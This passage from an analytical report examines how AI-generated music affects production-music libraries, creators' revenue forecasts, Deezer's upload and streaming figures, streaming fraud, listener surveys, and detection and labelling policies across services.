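Growth had been much faster in 2024, when Epidemic Sound reported a 29 per cent rise in revenue. AI competition, which the company lists among its main risks, may have contributed to the slowdown. But growth recovered to 10 per cent in the first half of 2026, again excluding currency effects, and to 14 per cent in the second quarter. Both business customers and individual creators contributed. Epidemic has also bought other companies and added new products, so some of this growth may not have come from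 licensing music.

The accounts are good evidence that demand for paid libraries had not collapsed by mid-2026. They are weaker evidence about musicians, because a library can keep its subscribers while buying fewer new tracks. Epidemic spent SEK 111 million on music in 2025, down from SEK 115 million in 2024. If it pays mostly in dollars, the stronger krona could explain the whole drop.

At the fees Music Week reports, SEK 111 million would buy about 1,400 to 6,300 tracks. That sum is only 6 per cent of Epidemic's revenue. Musicians also receive streaming royalties and bonuses, which are presumably included in the company's SEK 286 million cost of sales. Even if all of that went to musicians, they would receive about 22 per cent of revenue in total.

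### AI tools that start from human recordings

Epidemic launched four AI products in 2025. Voices generates voiceovers using models built on professional actors' recordings. Assistant lets users search for music by describing what they need. Adapt changes existing tracks, down to individual stems, so editors can fit the music to a scene. Studio analyses an uploaded video and drafts a soundtrack from Epidemic's human-made music and sound effects.

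Epidemic says finding and fitting music for a video of one to three minutes can take up to five hours, and that Studio returns a draft in seconds. If Studio works well, it removes much of a music generator's advantage, because video makers want a suitable track quickly and software can find one among 50,000 finished recordings instead of making a new one.

Adapt resembles Splice's Variations, since both start from a particular human recording. But Epidemic set up a $1 million pool for musicians whose tracks its customers adapt, rather than promising a payment for each download. Because the pool is fixed, the average payment falls as the tool becomes more popular. Musicians would get an average of $2 per adaptation if customers made 500,000 in a year, and 20 cents if they made five million.

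Epidemic Sound's *Sustainability report 2025* says that musicians can opt out of having their tracks adapted, a clearer statement about consent than any Splice has published. The company raised its annual bonus from $3.7 million to $4.2 million. The bonus and the Adapt pool together come to $5.2 million, a little under 3 per cent of 2025 revenue.

Paying musicians for training data does not necessarily protect demand for their work. *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (2026) presents a theoretical model in which creators receive part of the revenue from an AI system trained on their work. Creators who can no longer sell their own work still earn money by supplying training data. They can even be better off as the system improves and replaces more of their sales, which gives them a reason to keep supplying data. In the model, demand for human work can recover if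 users must put a lot of effort into prompting to get good results.

The model contains no market data, and it fits a song generator better than it fits Adapt, where every result starts from a track that somebody chose. But it suggests that a library could treat its musicians fairly and still buy much less music from them.

### What generators offer a video maker

Video makers had free music long before good AI music generators existed. PMP Strategy's *Study on the economic impact of Generative AI in Music, and Audiovisual* (2024) notes that Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has given creators free access to a library of audio clips since 2017. Epidemic still grew by 29 per cent in 2024 despite that competition, so free music alone doesn't win over every paying customer.

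One reason may be that the music is already cheap for successful channels. Videos with Epidemic's music get about three billion views a day on YouTube and TikTok. Dividing the company's total revenue by those views gives about 17 cents per thousand, and the true cost is lower because some of the revenue comes from shops and streaming services. At that rate, the music for a video with 100,000 views costs about $17. A channel that earns a living from its videos gains little by saving $17 if the replacement might cause a copyright dispute.

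By contrast, a beginner whose videos get 200 views each pays the same subscription however few people watch, and has hardly any advertising income to lose in a dispute. Small channels therefore have the most reason to switch to a generator, much as beginners' leases are the part of the beat market most exposed to competition from generators.

AI music generators differ more in the legal protection they offer than in price. Suno leaves most of the legal risk with its users, but Eleven Music is cleared for commercial use and Mubert issues licence certificates. These protections weaken Epidemic's argument that AI-only companies cannot give businesses the legal certainty they need.

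Epidemic's guarantees are limited too. According to its accounts, they vary between customers, and any it gives usually promise that the music doesn't infringe other people's rights, subject to "customary limitations of liability". Its main advantage is that it bought every track from a known musician and owns both copyrights, so it can show where the music came from if someone makes a false claim against a subscriber's video. A video maker with a generated track may have only a prompt history to show, as Willonius did when a stranger claimed "BBL Drizzy".

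The most serious competition could come from generators built into the platforms where people post their videos. TikTok's owner ByteDance, Meta and Google all have their own music-generation technology. A platform can offer generated music free because it earns money from the videos. It also runs the system that handles copyright claims, so it could presumably recognise its own generator's tracks and exempt them from claims. PMP Strategy expected such tools to be widely used once the large social networks built them into their services.

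### The forecast of a 24 per cent loss

A study that PMP Strategy carried out for CISAC projected that AI could put 24 per cent of music creators' revenue at risk by 2028. CISAC announced the result on 4 December 2024 in *Global economic study shows human creators’ future at risk from generative AI* (2024). The study expected production music to be hit especially hard, with AI taking about 60 per cent of music libraries' revenue.

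The method is simple. PMP Strategy first forecast what collecting societies would pay in for creators if generative AI did not exist. It then split that income by source and reduced each part by the share it expected AI to take:

| Source of creators' income | Expected loss to AI in 2028 |
|---|---|
| Digital services | 30% |
| Television and radio | 22% |
| Live and background music | 22% |
| CDs and video | 21% |

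Without AI, creators' income was forecast to grow from about €10 billion in 2023 to about €16 billion in 2028. AI would reduce the 2028 figure by €4 billion, to about €12 billion, which is still more than in 2023. The 24 per cent is therefore a loss of expected growth, not a cut in today's income.

The expected losses are the weak point, because PMP Strategy based them on interviews and workshops with collecting societies and industry experts, held when there was little displacement to measure. About 50 people took part, covering film and television as well as music. Their judgement may be good, but the precise percentages make the estimates look like measurements.

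Many of those experts also had an interest in a high number, as did CISAC, the client. CISAC says it commissioned the study "to show the enormous value that copyright works bring to Gen AI companies", and it used the results to call for stronger protection. PMP Strategy calls its view independent, but says it built and validated its assumptions with CISAC's team and the societies. A later report, discussed in CISAC's *AI could reduce music authors’ rights revenues in Spain*, estimates that about 28 per cent of Spanish copyright revenue is at risk by 2028. It relies on revenue forecasts from the Spanish society SGAE, so it adds little independent support.

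The study also leaves out some of the people most likely to be affected. It counts only the money that collecting societies handle, but Epidemic's musicians work outside the societies and live partly on one-off fees. The 24 per cent figure would not include the fees they would lose if Epidemic stopped buying music, or income lost from beat leases.

It is too early to test the forecast for 2028, but the study also gives figures for the years before it. The study forecast that the streaming market would grow by about 9 per cent a year between 2023 and 2025, while creators' share would fall from 8.0 per cent in 2024 to 7.5 per cent in 2025. These figures imply that creators' streaming income would rise by only 2 or 3 per cent in 2025. According to GEMA's *Annual Report 2025*, its streaming income rose by 10.5 per cent, from €288.5 million to €318.9 million, which is close to the study's forecast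 for growth without any AI.

GEMA's television income was almost unchanged, and its radio income fell by 11 per cent. GEMA lists background music in Germany, one of the areas the study considered vulnerable, among its main sources of growth. These results cover one society for one year, and new contracts or late payments can change them a good deal. They show no sign of the predicted losses, though the study expected most of the damage after 2025.

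### What happened when AI images entered a stock library

To establish what AI has done to paid work, researchers need to compare a market that AI entered with a similar one that it didn't. A forecast can't establish this. There seems to be no such study of music licensing. In a master's thesis on AI and the global supply of recordings, Kaczmarczyk (2025) writes that evidence of AI's real effects on music is scarce.

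*Creative work in the age of generative AI* (Makridis, 2026) compared artistic occupations that are more and less exposed to AI and found no clear short-term fall in earnings. The results for employment were less certain. However, the study measured exposure by how many of an occupation's tasks a language model could help with. Composers can lose work to Suno even if a language model is little use to them, so the study is only weak evidence about musicians.

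The closest good evidence comes from stock images, which businesses and journalists buy for much the same reasons that video makers buy background music. Goldberg and Lam (2025), in *Generative AI in Equilibrium*, studied a large platform that began accepting AI-generated images in December 2022. Sellers had to label them, and the platform banned them from some categories, mainly because of legal concerns about brand names. The banned categories show roughly what would have happened without AI:

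effect = change where AI images were allowed − change where they were banned

A measured loss can therefore mean either that sales fell or that they grew more slowly than in the banned categories. The platform charged the same prices for AI and human images throughout, so buyers did not choose AI images for a lower price.

The researchers have since revised their estimates. Goldberg (2026), in *Generative AI & Creative Goods*, gives the newer ones:

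| | 2025 estimate | 2026 estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Images produced | +78% | +136% |
| All active artists | +88% | +47% |
| Active artists not using AI | −23% | −29% |
| All image sales | +39% | +82% |
| Sales of images made without AI | fell substantially | −28% |

The large revisions are a reason not to rely on any exact figure. But in both versions, the market grew while people who worked without AI lost sales, and many of them left.

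The 2026 figures also allow a rough estimate of how many AI sales replaced human ones. For every 100 images the platform would have sold without AI, it sold 182, of which 110 were made with AI and 72 without. Human artists therefore lost 28 sales, so about a quarter of the AI sales replaced human work and the rest were additional. PMP Strategy assumed a much higher share for music streaming. It expected about €10 billion of AI revenue in 2028 to replace revenue from human music and only €1.4 billion to be new, which makes the replaced share almost 90 per cent.

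Neither ratio applies directly to background music. Image buyers paid a monthly subscription for a set number of images, so some of the additional sales may have been subscribers using up their allowance, which would bring in no new money. The estimate of the human loss could also be too high if photographers who faced AI competition moved into the banned categories, since that would have raised sales there and made the losses elsewhere look larger.

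Even so, given the study, I think some displacement in production music is likely. A 28 per cent loss of sales at equal prices is large. AI images succeeded because buyers found them good enough or better suited to what they wanted, and background music has to meet a similar standard.

The effect may be smaller or slower at Epidemic, for two reasons. The image platform put AI and human work in the same search results, while Epidemic sells only human-made music, so subscribers who want a generated track have to go elsewhere and accept different legal terms. Image buyers also value pictures that nobody has used before, which favours AI because it can keep generating new ones. But a familiar guitar track does a cooking channel little harm, and using the same one every week may help viewers recognise the show.

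The way musicians are paid also affects when they would notice a loss. The photographers received a third of the net price of each licence, so their income fell as soon as buyers chose other images. Epidemic has already paid its musicians for the tracks in its catalogue, so they would lose income mainly when the company bought fewer new ones.

Outside music, *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (2026) found that the mass arrival of AI-written books reduced sales of human-written ones. Judge Chhabria found this kind of evidence of market dilution missing from the writers' case against Meta. The labels would still need to show the same effect for recordings.

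*Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?* (2026) examined Pixiv, a site for manga-style art, after the launch of a well-known image generator. Illustrators who didn't adopt AI as a main tool posted less, and their work got less attention from viewers. Comic artists were less affected, because a comic needs characters and a style that stay consistent from one picture to the next. By analogy, a composer who sells single background tracks is more exposed to competition from AI than one who scores a whole series, where themes have to return in different versions across episodes.

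## Deezer: AI uploads, listening and streaming fraud

AI and human work cost the customer the same on a streaming service, as they do on the stock-image platform. Deezer, a streaming company founded in Paris in 2007, has checked incoming music for fully AI-generated tracks since January 2025. It publishes how many arrive and roughly how much people play them. Only plays earn money from the royalty pool, though most of the headlines are about the number of arrivals.

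### Half the uploads

Deezer's daily count rose ninefold in 17 months. MusicRadar's *Slop of the pops* gives the early totals, and The Next Web's *Over half the music uploaded to Deezer is now AI* (2026) gives most of the percentages. The January 2026 figures come from Chaoszine, the April 2026 total from The Next Web (2026) and the June figures from Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026). Dividing each count by its percentage gives the total number of uploads, and subtracting the AI tracks leaves the last column:

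| Month | AI tracks a day | Share of uploads | All other tracks a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 10,000 | 10% | 90,000 |
| April 2025 | 20,000 | 18% | 91,000 |
| January 2026 | 60,000 | 39% | 94,000 |
| April 2026 | 75,000 | 44% | 95,000 |
| June 2026 | 90,000 | about 50% | 90,000 |

The last column hardly changes. AI tracks have added to the music Deezer was already receiving, and there is no sign that human musicians have stopped releasing songs. On the image platform, by contrast, many artists who didn't use AI left. The column includes AI-assisted music and any generated tracks that Deezer missed, so purely human work could still have declined somewhat.

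Deezer announced in its headline that AI music had passed 50 per cent of new uploads, but its notes specify that this happened on peak days, so the average for June may have been slightly lower. In October, Wendel (2026) still reported nearly 90,000 tracks a day for Deezer in *AI music toggle lets users filter content*, which suggests that growth had at least paused.

Wendel also gives a total of 42 million AI tracks detected between January 2025 and August 2026, but the daily counts add up to only about 32 million. Deezer doesn't explain the difference, though it may have found the other 10 million by rescanning older music.

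Other services report similar proportions. Roughly a third of Apple Music's monthly uploads are fully AI-generated (Barmack, 2026, *Apple Music's Big AI Test*). Tidal, a smaller service, put its share at 43 per cent over 90 days and above 60 per cent on 6 November (Giella, 2026, *Tidal Music takes a stand against AI music*). The similarity isn't surprising, because musicians must upload to most of these services through labels and distributors, which tend to send the same track everywhere.

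### What people play

Fully AI-generated music accounts for only 1 to 3 per cent of streams on Deezer, and the company found that up to 85 per cent of those streams were fraudulent in 2025. What is left is a rough measure of real listening:

real listening = AI share of streams × share of those streams that are genuine

Plays in which a person chose an AI track make up between 0.15 per cent (1% × 0.15) and 0.45 per cent (3% × 0.15) of all streams, or between about one play in 670 and one in 220.

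The estimate combines a 2026 share of streams with a 2025 fraud rate. That rate was "up to" 85 per cent, so the actual figure may be lower. If 70 per cent of the streams were fake, real listening to AI-generated music would be 0.3 to 0.9 per cent of all streams.

When Deezer introduced AI tags in 2025, AI tracks had about 0.5 per cent of streams, and up to 70 per cent of those streams were fake, according to Value the Markets' *Music streaming service Deezer adds AI song tags in fight against fraud*. Real listening to AI tracks therefore made up about 0.15 per cent of all streams. That share has either stayed the same or as much as tripled, while daily AI uploads have more than quadrupled since April 2025.

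A more serious problem is that Deezer keeps the AI tracks it detects out of its recommendations and editorial playlists, which it gives as the reason for their small share of listening. Its figures therefore can't show how much people would listen to AI tracks if it recommended them like any others.

Apple Music, by comparison, relies on labels and distributors to declare AI and pays royalties on AI music as usual, according to zinstrel in *TIDAL Says Fully AI-Generated Music Won't Earn Royalties*. Barmack reports that AI tracks get less than 0.5 per cent of listening on Apple Music, which is close to Deezer's range excluding fraudulent plays. This makes it less likely that Deezer's policy alone explains the low demand. The evidence would be stronger if Apple had said whether its figure includes fake plays and whether it limits AI tracks in its recommendations.

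Barmack is probably right to conclude that the songs "aren't landing with consumers", but comparing half of uploads with 1 or 2 per cent of streams exaggerates the point. Most streams go to songs that are already popular, and new releases by unknown humans also get few plays. *Tidal bans fully AI-generated music from December 9* (Boles, 2026) reports that Tidal has tagged about 27 million AI tracks, 6.3 per cent of its catalogue, and that 96 per cent of them had no streams in three months. Working out how much of this is due to AI would require knowing what percentage of human tracks by new artists, uploaded in the same weeks, also had no streams.

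The financial effect so far looks small. Paid subscriptions brought the recorded-music industry about $16.6 billion in 2025. If AI tracks had received 0.15 to 0.45 per cent of that, they would have earned $25 million to $75 million, compared with growth of about $1.9 billion in the whole market that year. The loss to human musicians would be even smaller, because without AI tracks some of those plays would have gone to free background music or not happened at all. The result could be very different on a service that recommended AI music freely.

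### How fake plays take money from the pool

In the earlier example, an artist with one million of the 100 million streams earns $10,000 from a $1 million pool. If a fraudster adds one million fake streams, the total rises to 101 million, and the fraudster and the artist each get $9,901, so the artist loses $99. If the service detects and excludes 85 per cent of the fake streams, the fraudster gets about $1,500 and the artist loses $15.

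Together, musicians lose as much as the fraudster gains, but each loses so little that hardly anyone would notice. Deezer can say that AI music has little effect on human artists' royalties because it excludes the fake streams it detects. It can't exclude the ones it misses, and its 85 per cent figure doesn't count them.

AI music generators help with streaming fraud by supplying many tracks. *How AI-generated songs are fueling the rise of streaming farms* (McEvoy, 2025) explains that fraudsters used to run up millions of plays on a few songs, which made unknown artists look suspiciously popular. Now they can upload huge numbers of generated songs and play each one a few thousand times.

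The best-documented case is Michael Smith, a North Carolina musician who used as many as 10,000 bot accounts at a time, according to *Man used AI songs and 10,000 bots to collect $8M* (Compton, 2026). The bots produced 80.9 million streams in one month of 2023 (WSOC TV, *Cornelius man sentenced to prison for streaming music fraud scheme*, 2026). Across 10,000 accounts, that is about 8,090 streams each, or 270 a day. With three-minute songs, each account would have been listening for more than 13 hours a day.

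Smith had uploaded hundreds of thousands of songs. If 80.9 million streams were spread evenly over 200,000 of them, each would get about 400 plays. A track with 400 plays a month doesn't stand out, but it would pass Spotify's current minimum of 1,000 streams a year in its third month.

Checking the accounts works better than checking the songs in a case like this. Deezer pays the full royalty rate on only a user's first 1,000 streams and much less on the rest. Under that cap, Smith's 10,000 accounts could have earned the full rate on at most 10 million of the 80.9 million streams. At the earlier round rate of a cent a stream, 1,000 streams bring in $10, roughly the price of a monthly subscription.

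In March 2026, Smith pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit wire fraud, and on 6 October he was sentenced to 18 months in prison (US Department of Justice, *North Carolina Man Sentenced To 18 Months In Prison*, 2026). Prosecutors had asked for closer to four years (Cooke, *Music industry welcomes eighteen month prison sentence for streaming fraudster*, 2026). Smith also agreed to return the $8 million he had made between 2017 and 2024. His lawyers argued that the scheme hadn't really affected any artists or songwriters. The arithmetic above would lend some support to that claim for each individual artist, but not for artists as a group.

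The scheme began five years before Suno was founded. Bots play songs regardless of how they sound, so better generators make little difference to this sort of fraud. Cheaper generation and unlimited downloads matter more, so Suno's download limits could help.

Most streaming fraud on Deezer probably doesn't involve AI tracks. Fraud made up 8 per cent of all streams in 2025. If AI tracks get 1 to 3 per cent of streams and 85 per cent of those are fake, they account for 0.85 to 2.55 percentage points of the 8, or between a tenth and a third of the fraud. Some of the other fake plays presumably went to human artists who wanted to look more popular.

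Larger estimates of the damage often start from AI's share of uploads, which is much higher than its share of streams. McEvoy quotes an estimate of "a billion dollars minimum" in losses from Morgan Hayduk, whose company Beatdapp sells fraud detection. Hayduk estimates that each percentage point of the streaming market is worth a couple of hundred million dollars, and McEvoy sets this beside Deezer's finding that 18 per cent of uploads were AI-generated. AI tracks had about 0.5 per cent of Deezer's streams at around that time. At Hayduk's rate, that share would be worth about $100 million worldwide, before the services removed any fake plays. A billion dollars may be a fair estimate for streaming fraud of every kind, but the upload figure is not evidence for it.

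### What listeners notice and what they say they want

In November 2025 the polling company Ipsos surveyed 9,000 people in eight countries for Deezer. The respondents heard two AI songs and one made by humans, and 97 per cent couldn't tell which was which. The figure, which newspapers have repeated widely, suggests that AI songs can pass for human ones.

Only 3 per cent of people identified all three songs correctly, whereas guessing "AI" or "human" at random for each song would give a success rate of 12.5 per cent. Either the AI songs sounded more human than the human one, or many people answered that they didn't know and Deezer counted that as a failure. With only three songs, the choice of songs could also have produced the result. The test can't show how often people would fail with a different set, or whether they enjoyed the AI songs as much as the human one.

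Ipsos repeated the survey a year later, and Wendel (2026), in *Deezer-Ipsos Survey*, gives the results. Deezer published these alongside some data of its own:

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Want to know when a service recommends fully AI-generated music | 73% | 72% |
| Want it kept out of the main charts | 52% | 60% |
| Would listen at least once out of curiosity | 66% | 61% |
| Would like to filter it out | 45% | 41% |

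Opposition to AI in the charts has grown and curiosity has fallen, yet slightly fewer people want a filter. Respondents were more tolerant of AI as a tool. In 2026, 54 per cent thought it unacceptable for a favourite artist to create a full track with little human involvement, while 45 per cent accepted AI for mixing, mastering or producing, which could well include making the beat.

In the survey, 74 per cent of streaming users thought they had no fully AI-generated music in their playlists. But Deezer reports that of more than 53,000 people who joined it from other services in October 2026, 57 per cent had at least one such track.

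These are different groups of people, and a single AI track is enough for someone to be counted. If one song in a thousand were AI-generated and the songs were spread at random, 57 per cent of people with about 840 songs in their playlists would have at least one AI song. The figure is therefore compatible with AI music making up a tiny part of what people save. But it shows that AI tracks reach many real listeners on services other than Deezer, and most of them probably don't realise it.

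Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* reports that net interest in AI music, as measured by the research company Luminate, fell from −13 per cent in May 2025 to −20 per cent in November, with a marked decline among younger listeners. The net figure is the share of people who feel comfortable minus the share who feel uncomfortable. About a third were indifferent, so a score of −20 would mean roughly 23 per cent comfortable and 43 per cent uncomfortable. People were especially negative about new songs in the style of an existing artist. Type beats also aim for an existing artist's style, though listeners have tolerated human-made ones for years.

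Attitude surveys can't show how much a label affects listeners, because a person who says AI music should be labelled may still play a labelled song. To measure the effect, researchers would have to give the same track to two groups, label it for only one, and compare how the groups rated it or how soon they skipped it. Streaming services could easily run such a test when they introduce labels.

### AI acts with real audiences

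Some AI acts have found listeners. Breaking Rust, a project that openly uses AI, and Xania Monet have both reached the Billboard charts. Tracks by AI acts have millions of plays on the main streaming services, and Sienna Rose and Enlly Blue are among the best-known acts.

These acts show that some people will play a generated song, knowingly or unknowingly. This is consistent with the low overall share. Tidal's figures imply that about a million tagged tracks had at least one stream in three months, and a few successes among them are to be expected, since most human songs also fail. Play counts don't prove that a song has an audience, since Smith's bots generated more streams in a month than many successful singers do. A chart position or a record deal is better evidence, because chart companies check for manipulation and a label risks its own money.

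Xania Monet is also an awkward example of machines replacing artists, because Telisha Jones wrote the words and used Suno in place of a producer, musicians and a singer. The producer, beat maker and session players lost a possible job.

Chart companies have started to exclude AI music. In July 2026, the major labels asked for AI songs to be kept out of charts around the world (Tate, 2026, *Major labels call for AI slop songs to be banned*). A month later, Australia's record industry association, ARIA, decided to remove them from its charts (Barnett, 2026, *AI generated music. Banned from the charts, but still in your playlist*). Excluded songs lose the publicity of charting but still earn royalties.

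### How detectors work

Deezer's detector looks for patterns that a generator leaves in the sound. A generator's decoder repeats the same calculations over the whole track, which can leave faint, regular patterns that recorded instruments rarely produce. Software can detect these patterns, which people usually can't hear. Each generator leaves different patterns, so the detector can often identify which one made the track. Tidal, which uses another company's detector, attributes 94 per cent of its tagged tracks to Suno.

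Deezer says its detector misses about two in every 1,000 AI tracks and wrongly flags fewer than one in 10,000 human ones. At June's volumes, it would each day miss about 180 AI tracks and wrongly flag fewer than nine human ones. Those results are very good if they hold in practice, but they come from Deezer, which sells the detector to other companies, and they probably describe unaltered files from generators Deezer already knows. Deezer needs examples of a new generator's output to detect it reliably, though it says it is getting better at doing so without them.

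*Leaked Label Report Exposes Unlabeled AI Music on Streamers* (Houghton, 2026) describes a report by one of the three major labels that reached the Guardian in December. The report found that the same AI release could be labelled on one service but not on another, and that unlabelled tracks included some by Sienna Rose and Enlly Blue. It rated Deezer as the most consistent service, but Deezer acknowledged that tracks can go undetected when uploaders use special tools to disguise them.

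Disguising AI tracks affects Deezer's listening figures more than its upload count. Someone who uploads 10,000 tracks has little reason to disguise each one, but the owner of a track with millions of plays has a good reason. If the disguised tracks are the popular ones, Deezer could have a nearly correct count of AI uploads and still underestimate how much people listen to them. The leaked report doesn't establish how large this error is, and a major label has an interest in making the problem look serious.

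The gap is bigger for beats. Deezer, Apple Music and Tidal all count fully AI-generated music. If a rapper generates an instrumental with Suno and records verses over it, the song is AI-assisted and may not be counted at all. The detector might still pick up traces of AI in the beat, but the voice partly covers them, and mixing and mastering change the sound further. Even a perfect detector wouldn't classify the song as fully AI-generated, because the rapper recorded the verses.

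This group seems to be large. zinstrel cites a survey of AI music creators with chart success in which 90.4 per cent used Suno, but only 19 per cent described their work as fully AI-generated. The creators had reasons to play down the machine's role, and some, like Jones, may not call a song fully AI-generated if they wrote the lyrics. But even if Deezer's figures are exactly right, they may reveal almost nothing about how many hits with human vocals use a generated beat. A low share of AI listening is evidence that AI hasn't replaced singers, but AI could still be replacing beat makers.

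### Labels and bans

The services' rules also differ most over this kind of song. Tidal stopped paying royalties on fully AI-generated music in July 2026 and announced in November that it would delete all of it from 9 December. Boles points out that this costs Tidal little when almost nobody plays the tracks. Bandcamp, where fans buy music directly from artists, banned music "generated wholly or in substantial part by AI" in January. Beatport also refuses such music but allows AI tools for mixing, mastering and separating stems.

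| Service | Rule | A rapper's own verses over a generated beat |
|---|---|---|
| Deezer | Tags fully AI-generated music, keeps it out of recommendations, deletes it if it is tied to fraud or unplayed for six months | Probably unaffected |
| Tidal | Deletes fully AI-generated music | Allowed |
| Spotify | Labels some AI artists and says it doesn't promote AI-generated music | Probably unaffected |
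| Apple Music | "Made With AI" label if AI made a material part | Should carry the label |
| Bandcamp | Bans music made wholly or substantially by AI | Probably banned |
| Beatport | Bans music made wholly or substantially by AI | Probably banned |

Detection errors do more harm when a service deletes tracks than when it labels them. The company behind Tidal's detector puts its false positive rate below 0.02 per cent. Tidal has about 400 million tracks without an AI tag, so even at that rate a scan of the full catalogue could wrongly flag up to 80,000 human recordings. Boles found no mention of an appeals process.

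The stricter rules are also the hardest to enforce. Bandcamp doesn't scan uploads and relies on users to report suspicious music, according to The Verge Today's *Ai music is flooding streaming services but who wants it*. If most people can't recognise a complete AI song, they are unlikely to recognise an AI drum part behind a real voice. Beatport checks deliveries with Beatdapp's software, which should work better on the instrumental dance music the store mostly sells.

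Apple's label depends on whoever delivers the song to disclose AI use accurately, but that person may not know AI was used. BNN Bloomberg's *Music industry launches AI-generated content labels* (2026) reports that music industry organisations proposed a common set of AI labels in July 2026. Beat stores would need something similar for the information to reach the streaming services. A rapper who leases an unlabelled generated beat for $30 could declare in good faith that the song contains no AI, and unknowingly break Bandcamp's rules.
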